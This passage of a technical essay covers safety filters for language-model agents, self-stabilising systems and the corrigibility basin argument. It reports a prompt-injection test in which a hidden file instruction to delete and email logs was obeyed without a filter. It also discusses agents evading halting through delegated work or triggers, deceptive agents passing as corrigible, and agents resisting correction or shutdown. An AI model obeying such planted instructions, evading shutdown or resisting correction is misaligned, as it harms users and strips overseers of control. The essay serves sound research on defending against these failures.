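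### What the kernel leaves open

From a state outside the kernel, the designer has to set a weaker requirement than zero failures, such as a low probability of failure, limited damage or a return to safety. The car 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s can't avoid a crash, but full braking halves its impact speed. Under a requirement that only forbids crashes, braking and coasting are equally bad.

The boundary also depends on the model of the system. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 metres instead of 40 to stop from 20 m/s. With 45 metres left, a controller designed for a dry road will wrongly classify the car as able to stop in time. Planning for the wet road avoids this mistake but makes the car slow down earlier on dry roads too.

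The definition of failure matters just as much. If the company decides that holding unnecessary write permissions is itself a harm, Elevated joins the failure set. The backward iteration then removes Start as well, because 2% of jobs lead from there to Elevated. No policy can guarantee zero failures from Start any more, although the agent has not changed. The company would have to prevent the accident that grants the permissions or accept a small probability of it.

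For many systems, finding the kernel also requires too much computation. With 100 grid points for each variable, a system with three variables has a million states, and one with six has a trillion. Heim and Spröwitz report that approximations for particular classes of system generally reach six to ten dimensions. The file-maintenance example is easy only because it reduces the transcript, the files and the permissions to six states.

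Learned approximations can handle systems with more dimensions, but they lose the certainty that the kernel provides. Eisele and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot whose state has 17 dimensions. They first learned a model of its movement, then trained a safety component to avoid failures and states where the model was uncertain. During training, the robot failed at least 100 times less often than robots trained with the comparison methods. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, no training run had more than one failure. Eisele and colleagues caution that safety in the model carries over to the real system only as far as the model is accurate.

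## Safety filters for language-model agents

A company that runs a language-model agent often cannot retrain the model and may replace it within months, so a guarantee about one trained policy may be of little use. A safety filter is a separate component that checks each action the model proposes and replaces those that would endanger safety. *The Safety Filter*, a review by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), gives the usual definition. A monitor tests whether a proposed action preserves safety, a fallback policy supplies an action that does, and an intervention rule determines when the fallback takes over. In the file-maintenance example, the monitor would reject continuing in Elevated, and the fallback would revoke the permissions.

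A filter aims to guarantee safety from every reachable state. Suppose a set of states contains no failure, and from each state in the set the fallback is certain to keep the agent inside it. If the monitor passes only actions that are also certain to keep the agent inside, the agent never leaves the set, whichever model proposes the actions, even one controlled by an attacker. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this for the largest such set, the viability kernel. The agent must start inside the set, a condition that *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) applies to filters in general.

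### A safety value learned from text

Most early filters protected robots, whose state is a few measured quantities. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposed extending them to generative AI. For example, a chatbot giving kitchen advice would specify a microwave-safe bowl before the user heated the wrong one. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues built such a filter, ReGuard, for agents that perceive the world only through text.

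ReGuard estimates the safety value function from the history of text observations and actions. Pandya and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, so that its score for each possible output estimates the safety margin the agent can still keep after choosing that output. A negative score means that failure is unavoidable. The sign of a score shows whether to intervene, and the highest score shows what to do instead, so one network serves as both monitor and fallback. The training signal came from simulated outcomes, such as the distance to an obstacle, so nobody had to label text as safe or unsafe.

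In the main test, an agent steers a simulated car past two obstacles, choosing left, right or straight ahead every half second. The table shows what happened when each system did all the steering.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that receives the exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
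| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The comparison with GPT-5 is weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger. ReGuard's monitor also underestimated the risk of failure, flagging only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own fallback failed. ReGuard approximates the ideal of safety from every reachable state, but Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee.

In the second environment, a shopping agent had five actions to bring a cart below a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the model ReGuard was built from succeeded from five. In the third, the agent could only advise a driver simulated by another language model. With ReGuard intervening when needed, the failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who followed only urgent-sounding advice.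 ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering choice, so this was mainly a test of persuasion.

### Looking one step ahead

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, which they retrained on 200,000 driving examples labeled by whether an action caused a crash at the next step. LlamaGuard has no fallback, so when it detected danger it stopped the simulation, at a point where a real car would still have been moving. Stopping gave it the lowest failure rate, but the car reached the goal no more often than with no filter.

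Adding a fallback hardly helped. One candidate steered almost as well as the policy with exact information when used for the whole drive, but it rescued few cars when LlamaGuard triggered it. By the time a crash was one step away, the car usually could no longer avoid it. A monitor has to intervene while its fallback can still succeed, so Pandya and colleagues trained the two together.

Training on outcomes requires a simulator, which many office tasks lack. An alternative that needs no simulator is to ask a language model what an action will lead to, as *SafePred* (2026) does for agents that operate computers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with four models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. On digital office work, blocking actions predicted to have bad outcomes raised every model's safety score by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used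 over six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe fell for three of the four models. Predictions also tended to miss more risks further ahead, where they would help a one-step classifier most.

When Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so that safe actions appeared dangerous and dangerous ones safe, one model's safety score rose from 85.1 to 90.1, but its task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent can score well on safety by doing very little, so a high safety score alone is not evidence that a monitor works.

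### Why refusing can be unsafe

Most guardrails for language models respond to danger by refusing, which blocks the output without replacing it. Pandya and colleagues argue that this is safe only if the situation stays safe while the agent does nothing. For example, a car heading for an obstacle keeps moving when the agent declines to steer it. Refusal is one fallback policy, and like any other, it needs evidence that it keeps the agent out of the failure set.

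Their environments favour this conclusion. The simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s and has no brake, and the shop completes the order after five actions even if the cart is over budget. In an ordinary online shop, an agent could abandon the cart without penalty. The argument is sound where events continue without the agent, but in many tasks they do not, and a filter can use stopping as its fallback.

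### A bound computed from logs

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a filter that relies on stopping and provably limits the probability that an agent triggers irreversible harm within $T$ tool calls. Building the filter takes four steps.

The first step reduces the transcript to a few true-or-false facts, such as "holds write permission" or "has received confirmation". Each combination of facts is an abstract state. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a person and ends the task.

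The second step estimates, from logs of earlier runs, how likely each action is to lead from one abstract state to another. Engineers list the possible outcomes of each action in advance, and the logs supply the frequencies. To allow for sampling error, Baheri and Wei consider every set of probabilities whose total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{(2^{k}-2)\,R}{\alpha}}.$$

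Here $n$ is the number of logged outcomes used for a given state and action, $k$ the number of possible outcomes, $R$ the number of state–action pairs with uncertain outcomes, and $\alpha$ the accepted chance that the logs are misleading. The method fixes $n$ before reading the logs and uses exactly the first $n$ outcomes, because earlier outcomes can affect how often an agent visits a state. If the logs contain fewer than $n$ outcomes, the method allows any probabilities over the $k$ possible outcomes.

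The third step computes the worst case. Let $\bar V_k(s)$ be the bound on the probability of harm within $k$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after halting, $\bar V_0$ is 0 in every other state, and

$$\bar V_k(s) = \max_{a\ \text{permitted in}\ s}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{s'} q(s')\,\bar V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where $q$ ranges over the probabilities that the logs have not ruled out. The first maximum assumes that the agent picks the most dangerous permitted action, and the second that the environment is as unfavourable as the data allow.

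The last step chooses which actions to permit. The algorithm starts with every action permitted, then forbids one action in one state at a time until the bound from the start state, $\bar V_T(s_0)$, is within the limit $\varepsilon$. It prioritizes removals that greatly reduce risk and would seldom affect a competent agent. A solution always exists, because an agent that may only halt does no harm.

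The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the logs, the true risk within $k$ steps is at most $\bar V_k(s)$ from every abstract state $s$, for every $k$ up to $T$ and every agent behind the filter. The operator can therefore change the language model without recomputing anything.

Baheri and Wei checked the theorem on a grid whose true probabilities they knew. With a risk limit of 10%, the filter certified a risk of at most 7.2%, and the true worst case was 0.9%. They then built a filter for a small file system from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent, none of which came near harm. A filter that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time, because the dangerous actions had never appeared in the logs. Their own filter treated those actions as unknown and forbade 4.2% of state–action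 pairs, which was enough to stop the adversary. Forbidding every pair that appeared fewer than ten times was also safe, but ruled out 80.2% of them.

Seven agents ran behind this filter, the scripted one and six versions of Qwen2.5, a family of small open models. Each ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of them a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and then email them out. Without the filter, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from zero to 84.7%. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes was unsafe. The largest model, at its most predictable setting, obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes without the filter. The filter blocked the deletions, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3%. A mid-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a blocked call it went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

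### What a limit at the start leaves open

The theorem covers every abstract state, but the algorithm stops forbidding actions as soon as the bound from the start state is low enough. The bound from other states is still valid but may be close to 1.

The file-maintenance agent shows how this can happen. Queued must count as unsafe here because halting doesn't cancel the deletion. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 outcomes of starting a job, 2% of which led to Elevated, and 1,000 outcomes of carrying on in Elevated, 40% of which led to Queued. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the formula puts the upper bound on each probability 4.7 percentage points above the observed rate. The bound from Elevated is then 44.7%, and the bound from Start is $0.067 \times 0.447$, or 3.0%. If the limit is 5%, the algorithm forbids nothing, and an agent in Elevated may carry on.

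More data can make this worse. With a limit of 1%, the filter based on 1,000 outcomes of each kind would have to forbid carrying on. With about 100,000 of each, the bound from Start falls below 1%, and the filter again permits carrying on. On Baheri and Wei's grid, the average true worst-case risk similarly rose from 0.2% to 0.8% as the logs grew from 2,500 to 12,000 episodes, because the filters forbade less.

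The gap is narrower than for an ordinary limit from the start, which by the $\delta/p$ bound guarantees little in states that the agent rarely reaches. The filter has to meet its limit for the worst possible agent, so its $p$ is the highest probability with which any permitted agent could reach a given state. If an agent can enter a dangerous state on purpose, $p$ is close to 1 and the limit applies there almost in full. The guarantee is weak in states that agents enter only by bad luck or through an outside disturbance. The algorithm considers forbidding actions only in states that the worst-case agent visits from the start. If a state is unreachable in the model, every action there stays permitted.

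A designer can fix this with the existing theory by listing the states that matter and requiring $\bar V_T(s) \le \varepsilon$ for each of them as well as for the start. The same logs suffice because the theorem holds for all filters and all states at once. In the example, the filter would forbid carrying on in Elevated but still allow revoking the permissions or halting. However, logs contain few outcomes from rarely visited states. If an action in such a state could cause harm, the bound is likely to be too high, and HALT would often be the only action allowed.

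*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead applies the limit separately in each state, to the risk over the next few steps. If no action meets the limit, the filter permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe. It treats rare states the same as common ones, but it doesn't count the risk already taken, so the total risk over a long task can exceed the limit.

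A limit on the probability of failure from the start also makes it harder for a filter to leave safe agents alone. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) restate a known result that a filter with zero tolerance can stop every unsafe policy without interfering with any safe one. They prove that this is impossible in general once the limit is above zero. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the limit on failure is 50%. An agent is within the limit if it would take the fatal door in only one room, but not if it would take it in both. When an agent reaches for the fatal door in one room, the filter has no information about what it would have done in the other. As in Haviv's example, whether the action is acceptable depends on a branch that did not happen. The designer can decide beforehand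 in which room to allow the fatal door, but the filter will then block agents that would take it only in the other room, even though they are within the limit.

### Do the facts capture all that matters?

Baheri and Wei's theorem assumes that what happens next depends only on the abstract state and the action, not on the rest of the transcript. They test this by checking whether outcomes also depend on the previous state. In the file system, none of the 15 state–action pairs with enough data showed such a dependence. When they deliberately removed the record of confirmation from the abstract state, four of seven pairs did. The test can reveal a bad choice of facts for the abstract state, but passing it doesn't prove the choice is good, because the test covers only situations in the logs and looks back only one step.

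They also show that if the outcome probabilities can vary with the hidden history by a total of $\eta$, the bound rises by at most $T\eta/2$. With $T = 10$, an $\eta$ of 0.08, about what they measured in the file system, could add 40 percentage points to a bound that was meant to stay below 5%. The measured value was well within what chance alone would produce, so the true $\eta$ may be zero, but the data can't establish that it is small enough.

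The filter must also determine the facts correctly. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Shawn Ray (2026) distinguishes facts a program can check, such as how much money an agent has sent to one recipient today, from facts that need judgement, such as whether an email contains personal data. A classifier that makes such judgements will sometimes be wrong, and Baheri and Wei's bound doesn't include its errors.

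### Is the list of outcomes complete?

Engineers can safely list outcomes that never occur, which only loosens the bound, but leaving out one that can occur breaks the guarantee. The danger is greatest where they list a single outcome, because the method then treats it as certain and estimates nothing from the logs. If they assume that revoking permissions always works, the filter will treat agents as back in Normal even when the command fails. At PocketOS, a list that included "deletes the volume" but not "deletes the backups too" would have missed most of the harm.

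Software tools make it hard to list every reachable state, because a call may time out and still take effect, or finish only half its work. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) tracks every state compatible with the evidence so far and allows an action only if it preserves safety in all of them. It also counts effects that occur after the task has ended. This method is more cautious than assuming a single known state, but it still depends on a correct model of what each tool can do.

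### Is halting always possible and safe?

Ray gives the best case for assuming that blocking an action is safe. He defines harm by the actions that the agent carries out. A blocked action has no outside effect, so it cannot break a rule such as "never send personal data to an unapproved address". For rules of this kind, blocking is safe by definition. However, Ray notes that the definition ignores any effects of the delay, and those effects are what put Pandya and colleagues' car in danger.

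A good agent should also sometimes halt without being told to. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should, requires an agent to stop at once if a tool's output shows that continuing would cause unforeseen harm.

The assumption that halting is safe fails when the agent has already started something that halting doesn't stop. Suppose the designers of the file-maintenance filter count only Lost as unsafe and assume that HALT is safe in Queued. The algorithm can then forbid every action in Queued except HALT and certify a risk of zero from Start. The scheduled deletion still runs, and the company loses its files even though the certificate looks valid.

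*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other ways that halting an agent can fail to prevent harm. The agent may have delegated work to another agent or launched a program that keeps running. A program may even be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so halting the agent triggers the task. The paper recommends keeping protected records of everything each agent starts, disabling such triggers before halting the agent, and having a trusted replacement take over any service that must continue. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that diverts electricity from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and they take days to return to capacity.

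A filter can allow for these cases if its designers treat HALT as an ordinary action with its own possible outcomes. The bound may then be above zero even for an agent that only halts, and some limits will become impossible to meet.

### Does the environment react to the agent?

One certificate can serve every model only if the environment responds to an action in the same way regardless of which model takes it. This is plausible for a file system, which deletes a file for any program with permission, but less plausible when the agent deals with people. The simulated driver who followed only urgent advice did the opposite of what a calmer message recommended. If the filter recorded both calm and urgent messages as "advise left", a model that wrote calmly would get different results from one that wrote in capitals, and logs from one would not reliably predict results for the other. Designers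 can make urgency part of the action, but they first have to know that it affects how people respond.

The bound still holds if the agent's behaviour changes, because the theorem already assumes the worst permitted choices. This covers a blocked agent that tries something else and an attacker who plants new instructions in a file, since both affect only what the agent chooses. The bound might not hold if an attacker could change what a permitted tool does, because the logged probabilities would no longer describe that tool's behaviour.

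## Recovery after safety has been lost

A guarantee that an agent will stay inside a safe set does not cover an agent that is already outside it. Recovery is the agent's return to the intended safe region by its own later actions. A file-maintenance agent recovers if it notices that it holds permissions it should not have and revokes them. (If someone restarts the agent from a known state instead, that is a reset.)

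### Closure and convergence

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra studied groups of machines that must cooperate although each can observe only its neighbours. He called a state legitimate if the group as a whole is working as intended. In the designs he knew, an error could leave the group in illegitimate states forever. *Self-stabilization in spite of distributed control* (Dijkstra, 1973) therefore defines a system as self-stabilising if it is certain to reach a legitimate state in a finite number of steps, whatever state it starts in.

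Gouda, Cobb and Huang (2006), in *Fault Masking in Tri-redundant Systems*, split this into two conditions, which they credit to a 1993 paper by Anish Arora and Mohamed Gouda. Closure means that every step from a legitimate state leads to a legitimate state. Convergence means that every run reaches a legitimate state. If $L$ is the set of legitimate states and $T$ is the wider set from which the system must return, the conditions are

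$$\text{closure: } s_t \in L \Rightarrow s_{t+1} \in L, \qquad \text{convergence: } s_0 \in T \Rightarrow s_t \in L \text{ for some } t.$$

In a self-stabilising system $T$ contains every state, but many useful systems can recover only from some states. In an example from Gärtner (1999), *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, a program switches a variable $x$ back and forth between 1 and 2, and a fault can set $x$ to 0. The designer adds a rule that changes 0 to 1, so $L$ is {1, 2} and $T$ is {0, 1, 2}. The program has no rule for $x = 3$, so it cannot recover from a fault that produces that value. Gärtner also requires $T$ to be closed, which means that neither the program nor the expected faults can take the system out of it.

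Convergence is an every-state guarantee whose named set is $T$, but it guarantees a return to safety, while other such guarantees rule out failure. It does not depend on the program's initial state, and Arora and Kulkarni (1998), in *Detectors and Correctors*, leave initial states out of their definition of a program. A designer could define the legitimate states as those reachable from the initial state, but Arora and Kulkarni find that proofs are often easier with a larger set.

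For the file-maintenance agent, we can treat Start, Normal and Done as legitimate states and the accident that leads to Elevated as a fault. The careful policy returns from Elevated in one step. If the command to revoke permissions failed one time in ten and the agent could retry it, the policy would still return with probability one, but no fixed number of steps would guarantee it. The careless policy does not converge, because it can lead to Queued, from which the agent cannot return to a legitimate state.

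### A ring of machines that repairs itself

Dijkstra did not know at first whether a self-stabilising system of this kind could exist. He spent months alternating between looking for one and trying to prove that none existed. *Self-stabilizing Systems in Spite of Distributed Control* (Dijkstra, 1974) presented three such systems. The simplest is a ring of machines that take turns.

Suppose four machines, numbered 0 to 3, share a printer that only one of them may use at a time. Each stores a number from 0 to 3 and can read the number of the machine before it, which for machine 0 is machine 3. The rules are:

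- Machine 0 may move when its number equals machine 3's. It then adds 1 to its own number, going from 3 back to 0.
- Any other machine may move when its number differs from that of the machine before it. It then copies that number.

A machine may use the printer only when it may move, so the legitimate states are those in which exactly one machine may move. If all four numbers are 0, only machine 0 may move. It changes its number to 1, and the right to move then passes around the ring to machine 1, machine 2, machine 3, and back to machine 0.

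Now suppose a fault scrambles the numbers to 1, 0, 2, 1. All four machines may then move. The table shows one possible sequence.

| Numbers stored by machines 0 to 3 | Machines that may move | Machine that moves next |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| 2, 0, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2, 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0 |
| 3, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 3, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 3 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

After five moves there is a single token again. Closure holds because a machine that moves loses its token and can pass one only to the next machine, so the number of tokens never rises. It never falls to zero either, because if machines 1, 2 and 3 cannot move, all four numbers are equal and machine 0 can move.

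Convergence is a little harder to prove. Machines 1, 2 and 3 hold at most three different numbers, so at least one of the four possible numbers is missing from them. These machines can only copy, and they run out of things to copy unless machine 0 moves. Machine 0 therefore keeps moving and eventually reaches a missing number. It then cannot move again until machine 3 has the same number, which can happen only after machines 1 and 2 have copied it. At that point all four numbers are equal and only machine 0 may move. This holds whatever the order of moves. Dijkstra's own proof shows that three possible numbers would be enough for four machines.

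Machine 0 needs a different rule from the others. If all four machines were identical and opposite machines began with the same number, an unlucky order of moves could preserve this symmetry forever, and the ring would never settle on one token.

No machine in the ring can tell whether the ring is in a legitimate state, because each one sees only its own number and a neighbour's. The rules that pass the token around in normal operation also remove the extra tokens after a fault, without a separate repair procedure.

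### Hiding a fault or returning from it

While the ring recovers, several machines may use the printer at once and spoil each other's pages. Gärtner classifies systems by what they preserve when faults occur.

| | Keeps making progress | May stop making progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stays safe throughout | Masking | Fail-safe |
| May be unsafe for a time | Nonmasking | No fault tolerance |

A masking system hides the fault completely. A nonmasking system misbehaves for a while and then returns to normal, as Dijkstra's ring does. A fail-safe system gives up the task to stay safe. The ground control system for the Ariane 5 rocket combined masking with fail-safe behaviour. It could hide the failure of one component, but after two failures in a row it stopped in a safe state, because a cancelled launch was better than losing the cargo or the launch site.

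Gouda and colleagues show how to add masking to a self-stabilising system. In their example, each computer in a network stores its distance from computer 0, whose own distance is 0. If a fault changes that 0 to 1, computer 0 will correct it, but a neighbour may read the wrong value first and spread the error. The modified network stores three copies of every value. No computer may use a value until its copies agree, and if they differ, a majority vote decides. A fault that changes one copy therefore has no effect on the neighbours. If a fault changes two copies in the same way, the majority vote selects the wrong value, but the network still recovers as the original network did.

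Masking and recovery both need redundancy, which Gärtner defines as states or actions that do not occur in runs without faults. Gärtner argues that a useful program cannot tolerate faults without it. Revoking permissions is a redundant action in this sense, because a file-maintenance agent that goes from Start to Normal to Done never has to do it. Tests on ordinary jobs therefore seldom exercise the agent's ability to recover. The means of recovery also has to survive the fault. If the accident that grants the extra permissions also disables the command for revoking them, the agent cannot recover.

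Recovery also needs time without new faults. Arora and Kulkarni assume that faults eventually stop, or at least pause for long enough, because a system under constant disturbance may never get back. Suppose a fault occurs at each step with probability $f$, and the system needs $r$ steps without a fault to return. It is then outside the legitimate states whenever at least one of the last $r$ steps had a fault, which is a share of

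$$1-(1-f)^r$$

of the time. With a fault in 1% of steps, a system that needs ten steps to recover is outside 9.6% of the time, while one that needs 100 steps is outside 63% of the time.

### What recovery adds to viability

Being in the viability kernel, where failure is still avoidable, is different from being able to return to the intended region.

| Situation | In the viability kernel? | Can return to the intended region? |
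|---|---|---|
| A room that is too warm, with working cooling | No, it has already failed | Yes |
| The file-maintenance agent in Elevated | Yes | Yes |
| The spaceship that can hover but no longer climb | Yes | No |
| The file-maintenance agent in Queued | No | No |

The overheated room is the main reason to want a recovery guarantee. Viability theory classes the room as a failure and requires nothing further, although it may matter a great deal whether the room stays too warm for a minute or a month. Fiacchini and colleagues' result about how loosened limits tighten again is a guarantee of this kind.

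Recovery does not help when the harm is irreversible. If the file-maintenance agent deletes the files and then revokes its permissions, it returns to Normal only if the definition of Normal ignores the missing files. If the state includes the files, no action leads from Lost back to Normal.

For a system that can suffer both kinds of harm, the designer can require the agent to return to $L$ without ever entering a set $H$ of irreversible failures. To find the states from which this is possible, begin with $W_0 = L$, assuming that the agent can stay in $L$ once it is there, and repeatedly add every state outside $H$ that has an action certain to lead into the current set:

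$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \{s \notin H : P(W_k \mid s,a) = 1 \text{ for some action } a\}.$$

The set $W_k$ contains the states from which the agent can be certain to return within $k$ steps. A round can add states, whereas the viability kernel calculation removes them. In the file-maintenance example, the first round adds Elevated and the next adds nothing. In the spaceship example, no round adds the state in which the ship can only hover.

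The number $k$ is useful because convergence alone doesn't limit how long recovery takes. A system that leaks one customer record per step outside $L$ leaks ten times as many records if it takes 1,000 steps to return instead of 100, but it converges in both cases. Gouda and colleagues describe several stronger guarantees. A fault-containing system recovers in time proportional to the severity of the fault. A superstabilising system keeps a chosen safety condition true while it recovers from a change in its network. A snap-stabilising system always meets its full specification, whatever state a fault leaves it in, but many systems cannot be made snap-stabilising.

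In 1999 Gärtner knew of only one commercial system that used a self-stabilising algorithm, and thought that temporary misbehaviour had held the method back. This objection is weak when a short violation does little harm, as with the room. If a violation could be fatal, the designer needs masking or a policy that stays in the viability kernel, with recovery as a backup for unexpected faults.

### Recovery in reinforcement learning

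In reinforcement learning, "recovery" often means getting out of danger before any violation has happened, as it does in *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). The agent has a task policy and a recovery policy, which handles safety. It first learns from recorded violations to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a violation. When the task policy proposes an action whose estimated risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy can then optimize mainly for reward. In simulation, the method achieved at least twice as many successes per violation as the next best method, and on a physical robot about three times as many.

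In Dijkstra's terms, this agent's legitimate states are the low-risk ones, and it recovers from risky states in which it has not yet failed. Training episodes end at the first violation, so the agent never learns what to do after one. The ReGuard filter also intervenes while failure is still avoidable. Ganai and colleagues' method is closer to convergence because it can also lead an agent back from outside the viability kernel.

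### The basin argument for corrigibility

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want, apply the idea of recovery to the design of those systems. The state includes the agent's goals and ways of reasoning, and a step may be a round of training, a new insight or the construction of a successor. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, calls an agent corrigible if, among other things, it helps its overseers find and correct errors, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible agent tends to become more so. If so, designers would only need to get an agent's values close enough to be in a "broad basin of attraction", not exactly right.

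His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The agent acts on its overseer's present preferences, including preferences about how the agent itself should behave.
2. Even a rough idea of those preferences is enough to predict that the overseer wants the off switch to work, does not want to be deceived, and wants the agent's understanding to improve.
3. The agent therefore helps to correct its own errors, and builds successors that are closer to what the overseer wants.
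4. Repeating this leads many different imperfect agents to an acceptable result.

The outcome depends on the agent's motive in the first step. An agent that pursues a distorted copy of its overseer's values for their own sake will want successors with the same distortion. It may accept correction as long as that serves its goals, but Christiano thinks that even a slight difference in values would make it an adversary.

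The second step is about prediction, and Christiano expects it to get easier as agents become more capable. He argues that judging whether a described plan would mislead someone is easier than devising a deceptive plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced the concept of corrigibility, suspects that this seems easy only from a human point of view. Today's language models can predict that a person who presses an off switch wants the machine to stop, which supports Christiano's view of the second step. This ability doesn't establish the first step, because an agent can predict what people want without caring about it.

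The last two steps contain the claims that a corrigible agent stays corrigible, which corresponds to closure, and that a partly corrigible agent becomes more so, which corresponds to convergence. Either could be true without the other. For example, a perfectly corrigible agent might preserve its corrigibility, while every agent with a small defect preserved the defect just as well.

### Does a corrigible agent stay corrigible?

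A corrigible agent has a reason to reject changes that would make it less corrigible. Similarly, a person who cares about honesty would refuse a drug that made lying slightly more attractive, partly because a second dose might then seem less objectionable. Christiano relies on this reasoning when he considers combining many copies of an agent into a more powerful one. The values of the combined agent may drift, but as long as it remains corrigible, it will keep trying to correct the drift.

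However, an agent can want to keep a goal and still lose it, because it can't foresee what it will conclude from what it learns later. Suppose a corrigible assistant adopts its supervisor's concerns, including concern for a close colleague. After reading more about human relationships, it decides that it would refuse any future order to harm that colleague. The exception may seem harmless and may never matter, but the assistant now has a goal that it will defend against its supervisor, even though it never chose to become less corrigible.

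*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025) describes another way to lose the property. An agent may accept correction only because it is unsure what people want, and as it learns more, it may become too confident to listen. One reader replied that a good reasoner never becomes impossible to correct. If the agent puts the odds at a billion to one in favor of having understood people, evidence a billion times more likely if it is wrong brings the odds back to even. The arithmetic is right, but the agent also has to interpret the evidence correctly. If its model of people is faulty, it may take people's frantic attempt to shut it down as a sign that they are confused.

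According to Gillen, Yudkowsky's original idea was an agent that keeps understanding that it may be flawed, however much it learns. Designers would have to get this one property right the first time, and could then improve everything else by trial and error. This version does not need a basin around corrigibility. It resembles Gärtner's requirement that a mechanism for detecting and correcting faults itself withstand them. Gillen thinks building such a property into a realistic general reasoner would be an impressive achievement, and nobody has yet shown how to do it.

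### Does a partly corrigible agent improve?

Some defects are easy to repair because they leave the means of repair intact. If a file-maintenance agent accepts instructions only through the company's ticket system, someone can submit a ticket telling it to accept instructions by email too. Now suppose a second agent obeys every instruction except those that would let anyone delete a certain archive. It may disobey only once in a million jobs, but it has a reason to resist any attempt to remove the exception. The first agent disobeys far more often but is much easier to fix, so how often an agent misbehaves is a poor measure of whether it is in the basin.

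The agent also has to recognise its defect before it can report it. Gillen gives examples from human psychology. A person may not discover a desire that seemed unattainable until they can satisfy it, or may follow a habit for years and reject it the first time they examine it closely. An AI system with comparable flaws could honestly report that it knew of none. Much like its developers, it would be guessing how it might change under conditions it had not yet met.

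Dijkstra's ring avoids this problem because its rules correct the fault without any machine having to detect it. But a corrigible agent has to judge what its overseer would want changed, and the fault may lie in that judgement.

A reader of Gillen's essay asked why the agent could not notice the change halfway, when the problem had begun to appear but the agent still wanted to help. Another compared the change to losing one's religion, which often takes years and passes through stages of doubt. Gillen accepts that some changes could be gradual. For example, an agent might slowly realise that it knows more than its overseer and feel obliged to say so. But he expects many changes to be quick, because an agent may need only a little thought to revise a belief once it pays attention to it. Neither side has data on how often an agent would give a useful warning.

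### Stability in many directions

A safe state is a basin of attraction only if the model returns to it after a small change in any direction. An AI model has at least millions of parameters, so it can change in at least as many directions, and a sceptic may doubt that it would return from all of them. If each of 10,000 directions had an independent 99.9% chance of being stable, the chance that all of them were stable would be $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 0.0045%.

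The weak point of this calculation is that it assumes independence. One mechanism can provide stability in many directions at once. Gravity pulls a ball back to the bottom of a bowl whichever way someone pushes it, and an agent's wish to remain corrigible might similarly counteract many kinds of drift.

Another reply, which Christiano himself makes, is that the agent is likely to change in only a few of the possible directions. He concedes that some small changes to a mind would make it stop being corrigible, but says that the likely errors cover only a small part of the space of possible minds. He compares a corrigible system to a walker at the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam. The designer's task is to build agents whose likely successors remain corrigible.

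How much this helps depends on how completely the likely changes avoid the unstable directions. Suppose that each update multiplies the agent's deviation in direction $i$ by $\lambda_i$, so that after $n$ updates an initial deviation $x_i$ has become

$$\lambda_i^n\,x_i.$$

The deviation shrinks if $\lambda_i$ is between 0 and 1 and grows if it is above 1. An unstable direction does no harm if the deviation there is exactly zero. But with $\lambda_i = 1.01$, a deviation of 0.0001 exceeds 1 after 926 updates. Having few likely directions is therefore reassuring only if none of them is unstable, or if someone can detect the growth in time.

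Ordinary training stabilises whatever it measures. If a change makes a model worse at predicting text, further training on text tends to reverse it. Nobody has a comparable measure of corrigibility. A deceptive agent can behave exactly like a corrigible one in training and receive the same score, so training does not favour the corrigible one. The basin argument relies on the agent and its overseers to make the corrections that training does not.

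### How the iteration would work

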